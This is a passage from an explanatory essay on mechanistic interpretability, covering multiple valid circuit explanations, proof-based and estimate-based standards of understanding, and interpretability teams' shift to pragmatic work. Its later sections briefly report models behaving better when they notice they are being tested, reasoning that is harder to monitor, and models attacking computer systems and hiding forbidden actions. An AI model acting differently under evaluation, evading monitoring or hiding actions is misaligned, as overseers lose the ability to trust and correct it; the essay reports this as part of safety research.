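|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Counting anything above 0.5 as "true" | false | true | true | true |
| Counting anything above 1.5 as "true" | false | false | false | true |

The neuron computes OR with a threshold of 0.5 and AND with a threshold of 1.5, and both descriptions of the same numbers are correct.

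The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under patching. For both algorithms, they found sets of neurons that matched the steps perfectly, with 159 such matches in total.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations that started from a circuit rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity. A large language model is far bigger than these networks but also learns far more tasks, so it is hard to guess whether it would have more explanations or fewer.

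One reply is that explanations which pass the same tests can still disagree about untested inputs. This hardly applies to XOR, which has only four inputs, apart from some added noise, so once a circuit gets all four right there is little else to test. But a language model can always be tested on another prompt. The bracket circuit in OpenAI's sparse model implied that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. An explanation in which the model counted brackets exactly would have done just as well on short lists but failed on long nested ones.

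Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Using the training images, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Someone could give the network and these circuits an image of a seven or a smudge, and count how many circuits still match the network's output. I expect the number would fall a lot, but probably not to one.

Testing on new inputs can't distinguish between explanations that agree on every input. Méloux and colleagues compare this with classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that posit different entities but predict the same motions. They suggest that people may have to state the purpose of an explanation and judge it by that purpose. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* that the problem is more basic, because nobody has a clear enough idea of what a circuit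 is. The essay began as an attempt to reconcile circuits with gradient descent, but the predictions changed a great deal with the precise definition of a circuit.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

A stricter test is what an explanation lets you prove about the model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers. Running such a model on every possible input proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but with four numbers from 0 to 63 this takes $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, runs.

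Now suppose you know that the model's attention head reads mostly from the largest number and copies it to the output. You can then check from the weights that larger numbers get more attention than smaller ones, and that copying raises the right logit. There are only $64^2 = 4{,}096$ pairs of numbers to compare. The proof is much shorter, but it has to allow for the worst case at each step, so the accuracy it guarantees is lower than the true accuracy. A good explanation gives a short proof and a guarantee close to the true accuracy.

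The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees.

The main obstacle was the part of the weights that no explanation describes. If 100 leftover terms each lie between −0.01 and 0.01 and their signs are random, they typically add up to about 0.1 at most. But a proof has to allow for the worst case, a total of 1.0, and such allowances compound from one step to the next. For the same reason, the limit that Yip and colleagues proved for their integral's error was much higher than the error they measured.

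### Models with fewer than 1,500 weights

The Alignment Research Center relaxes this standard from a proof to an estimate. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of tiny models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. The largest model the center thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next largest it has made a serious effort to understand has 432 parameters, and that effort failed.

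That model reads ten numbers one at a time and has to say where the second-largest was. It has 16 neurons, which it updates after each number $x$:

$$h \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{hi}x + W^{hh}h\big), \qquad \text{logits} = W^{oh}h$$

The three matrices contain 16, 256 and 160 weights. You could print them all on one page.

For Hilton, explaining a model means estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its structure instead of running it on examples. An estimate of 10%, on the grounds that there are ten possible answers, counts as such an explanation, though a very poor one. There are two ways to judge how good an estimate is.

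The practical test is to compare an explanation with random sampling. If a model is right 95% of the time, running it on 1,000 random sequences gives its accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. An explanation should estimate the accuracy at least as closely with the same amount of computation. Hilton would consider this a major breakthrough for most of the larger models in the collection.

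The more demanding way to test an explanation is to count surprise in bits, where an outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,024 counts as 10 bits. The total includes every coincidence the explanation relies on and whatever is still surprising about the model's accuracy once the explanation is known. Understanding is complete when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the model.

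No one seems to have reported a full explanation of the 432-parameter model since January 2026. This is sobering next to the circuits found in models with billions of parameters, though the two kinds of work have different aims. Hilton thinks the field has put too much effort into partly understanding very complex models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. A partial account of how a model answers the Dallas question can be correct but still not enough to calculate how often the model will get such questions wrong.

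The center wants these estimates because sampling can't find very rare failures. A model that does something catastrophic once in a billion conversations will almost certainly look safe in a test of a million. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the procedure the center hopes to use. It would record structure as training adds it to the model, use that structure to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and then train the model to lower the estimate. No person would have to read the explanation.

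### What the laboratories concluded

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. One reason, according to Nanda (2025) in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, was disappointment with the progress that the team and others had made. Another was that most existing methods struggle with the behaviours that now matter, which involve large models acting as agents and reasoning at length. The team now starts from a problem in AI safety, picks a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

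A favourite example of pragmatic interpretability comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at noticing that it was in a test. A direction for "this is a test" can be found by taking the difference between the model's activations on prompts about being in a test and on prompts about talking to a real user. When researchers subtracted such a direction from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that the ambition of near-complete understanding had been no use at all here.

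The team was also unhappy with how it had spent much of 2024. After six months of making sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, it had learned little about whether they were useful. It learned more by testing them on specific tasks. For instance, the team had predicted that a classifier built on a few readable features would do better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but when researchers already knew which concept they wanted, simpler methods worked better, which agrees with the benchmark results.

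*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also warns that researchers who work on toy models and small language models such as GPT-2 small may end up studying quirks of those models, because they differ so much from current systems. Much of the best-tested work on circuits comes from these models. The paper does not say that full reverse engineering is impossible or that everyone should stop, and it accepts that some researchers should keep following their curiosity.

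Anthropic's interpretability team, which traced the rhyme and the line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku, announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks' mechanisms fully by breaking them into readable components. Over the past year it has moved towards work that should help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing what models do at other levels of detail.

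The reasons are mostly that other work is too urgent to wait for full understanding. They don't imply that full understanding is out of reach. Companies have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch problems, and this may be getting less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take, and Lindsey wants to find out what led to such incidents.

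*An ambitious vision for interpretability*, a personal opinion piece by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, argues for continuing this research. It compares current methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, whereas a real debugger immediately shows which of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. It also argues that understanding should last longer than a quick fix, because someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

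The essay also describes progress. In 2022 the circuit for choosing a name needed 26 whole attention heads, while OpenAI's sparse models handle tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. But every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests its author can think of, so researchers have to use weaker tests and tighten them over time. In the sparse models, neurons picked at random are much less readable than those in the published circuits. The essay proposes a fully readable model on the level of GPT-1, from 2018, as the next goal.

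One reader objected that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. In practice, heads that compensate for one another make such structure hard to rule out. The reader added that if the aim is only to give more reliable answers than simpler methods do, it differs little from the approach DeepMind calls pragmatic.

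Cammarata is more hopeful because, if neurons are readable as they are, researchers can save labour by not training a second model and by having large numbers of AI agents run experiments on the network directly. The agents' explanations would still have to pass tests like the ones above.
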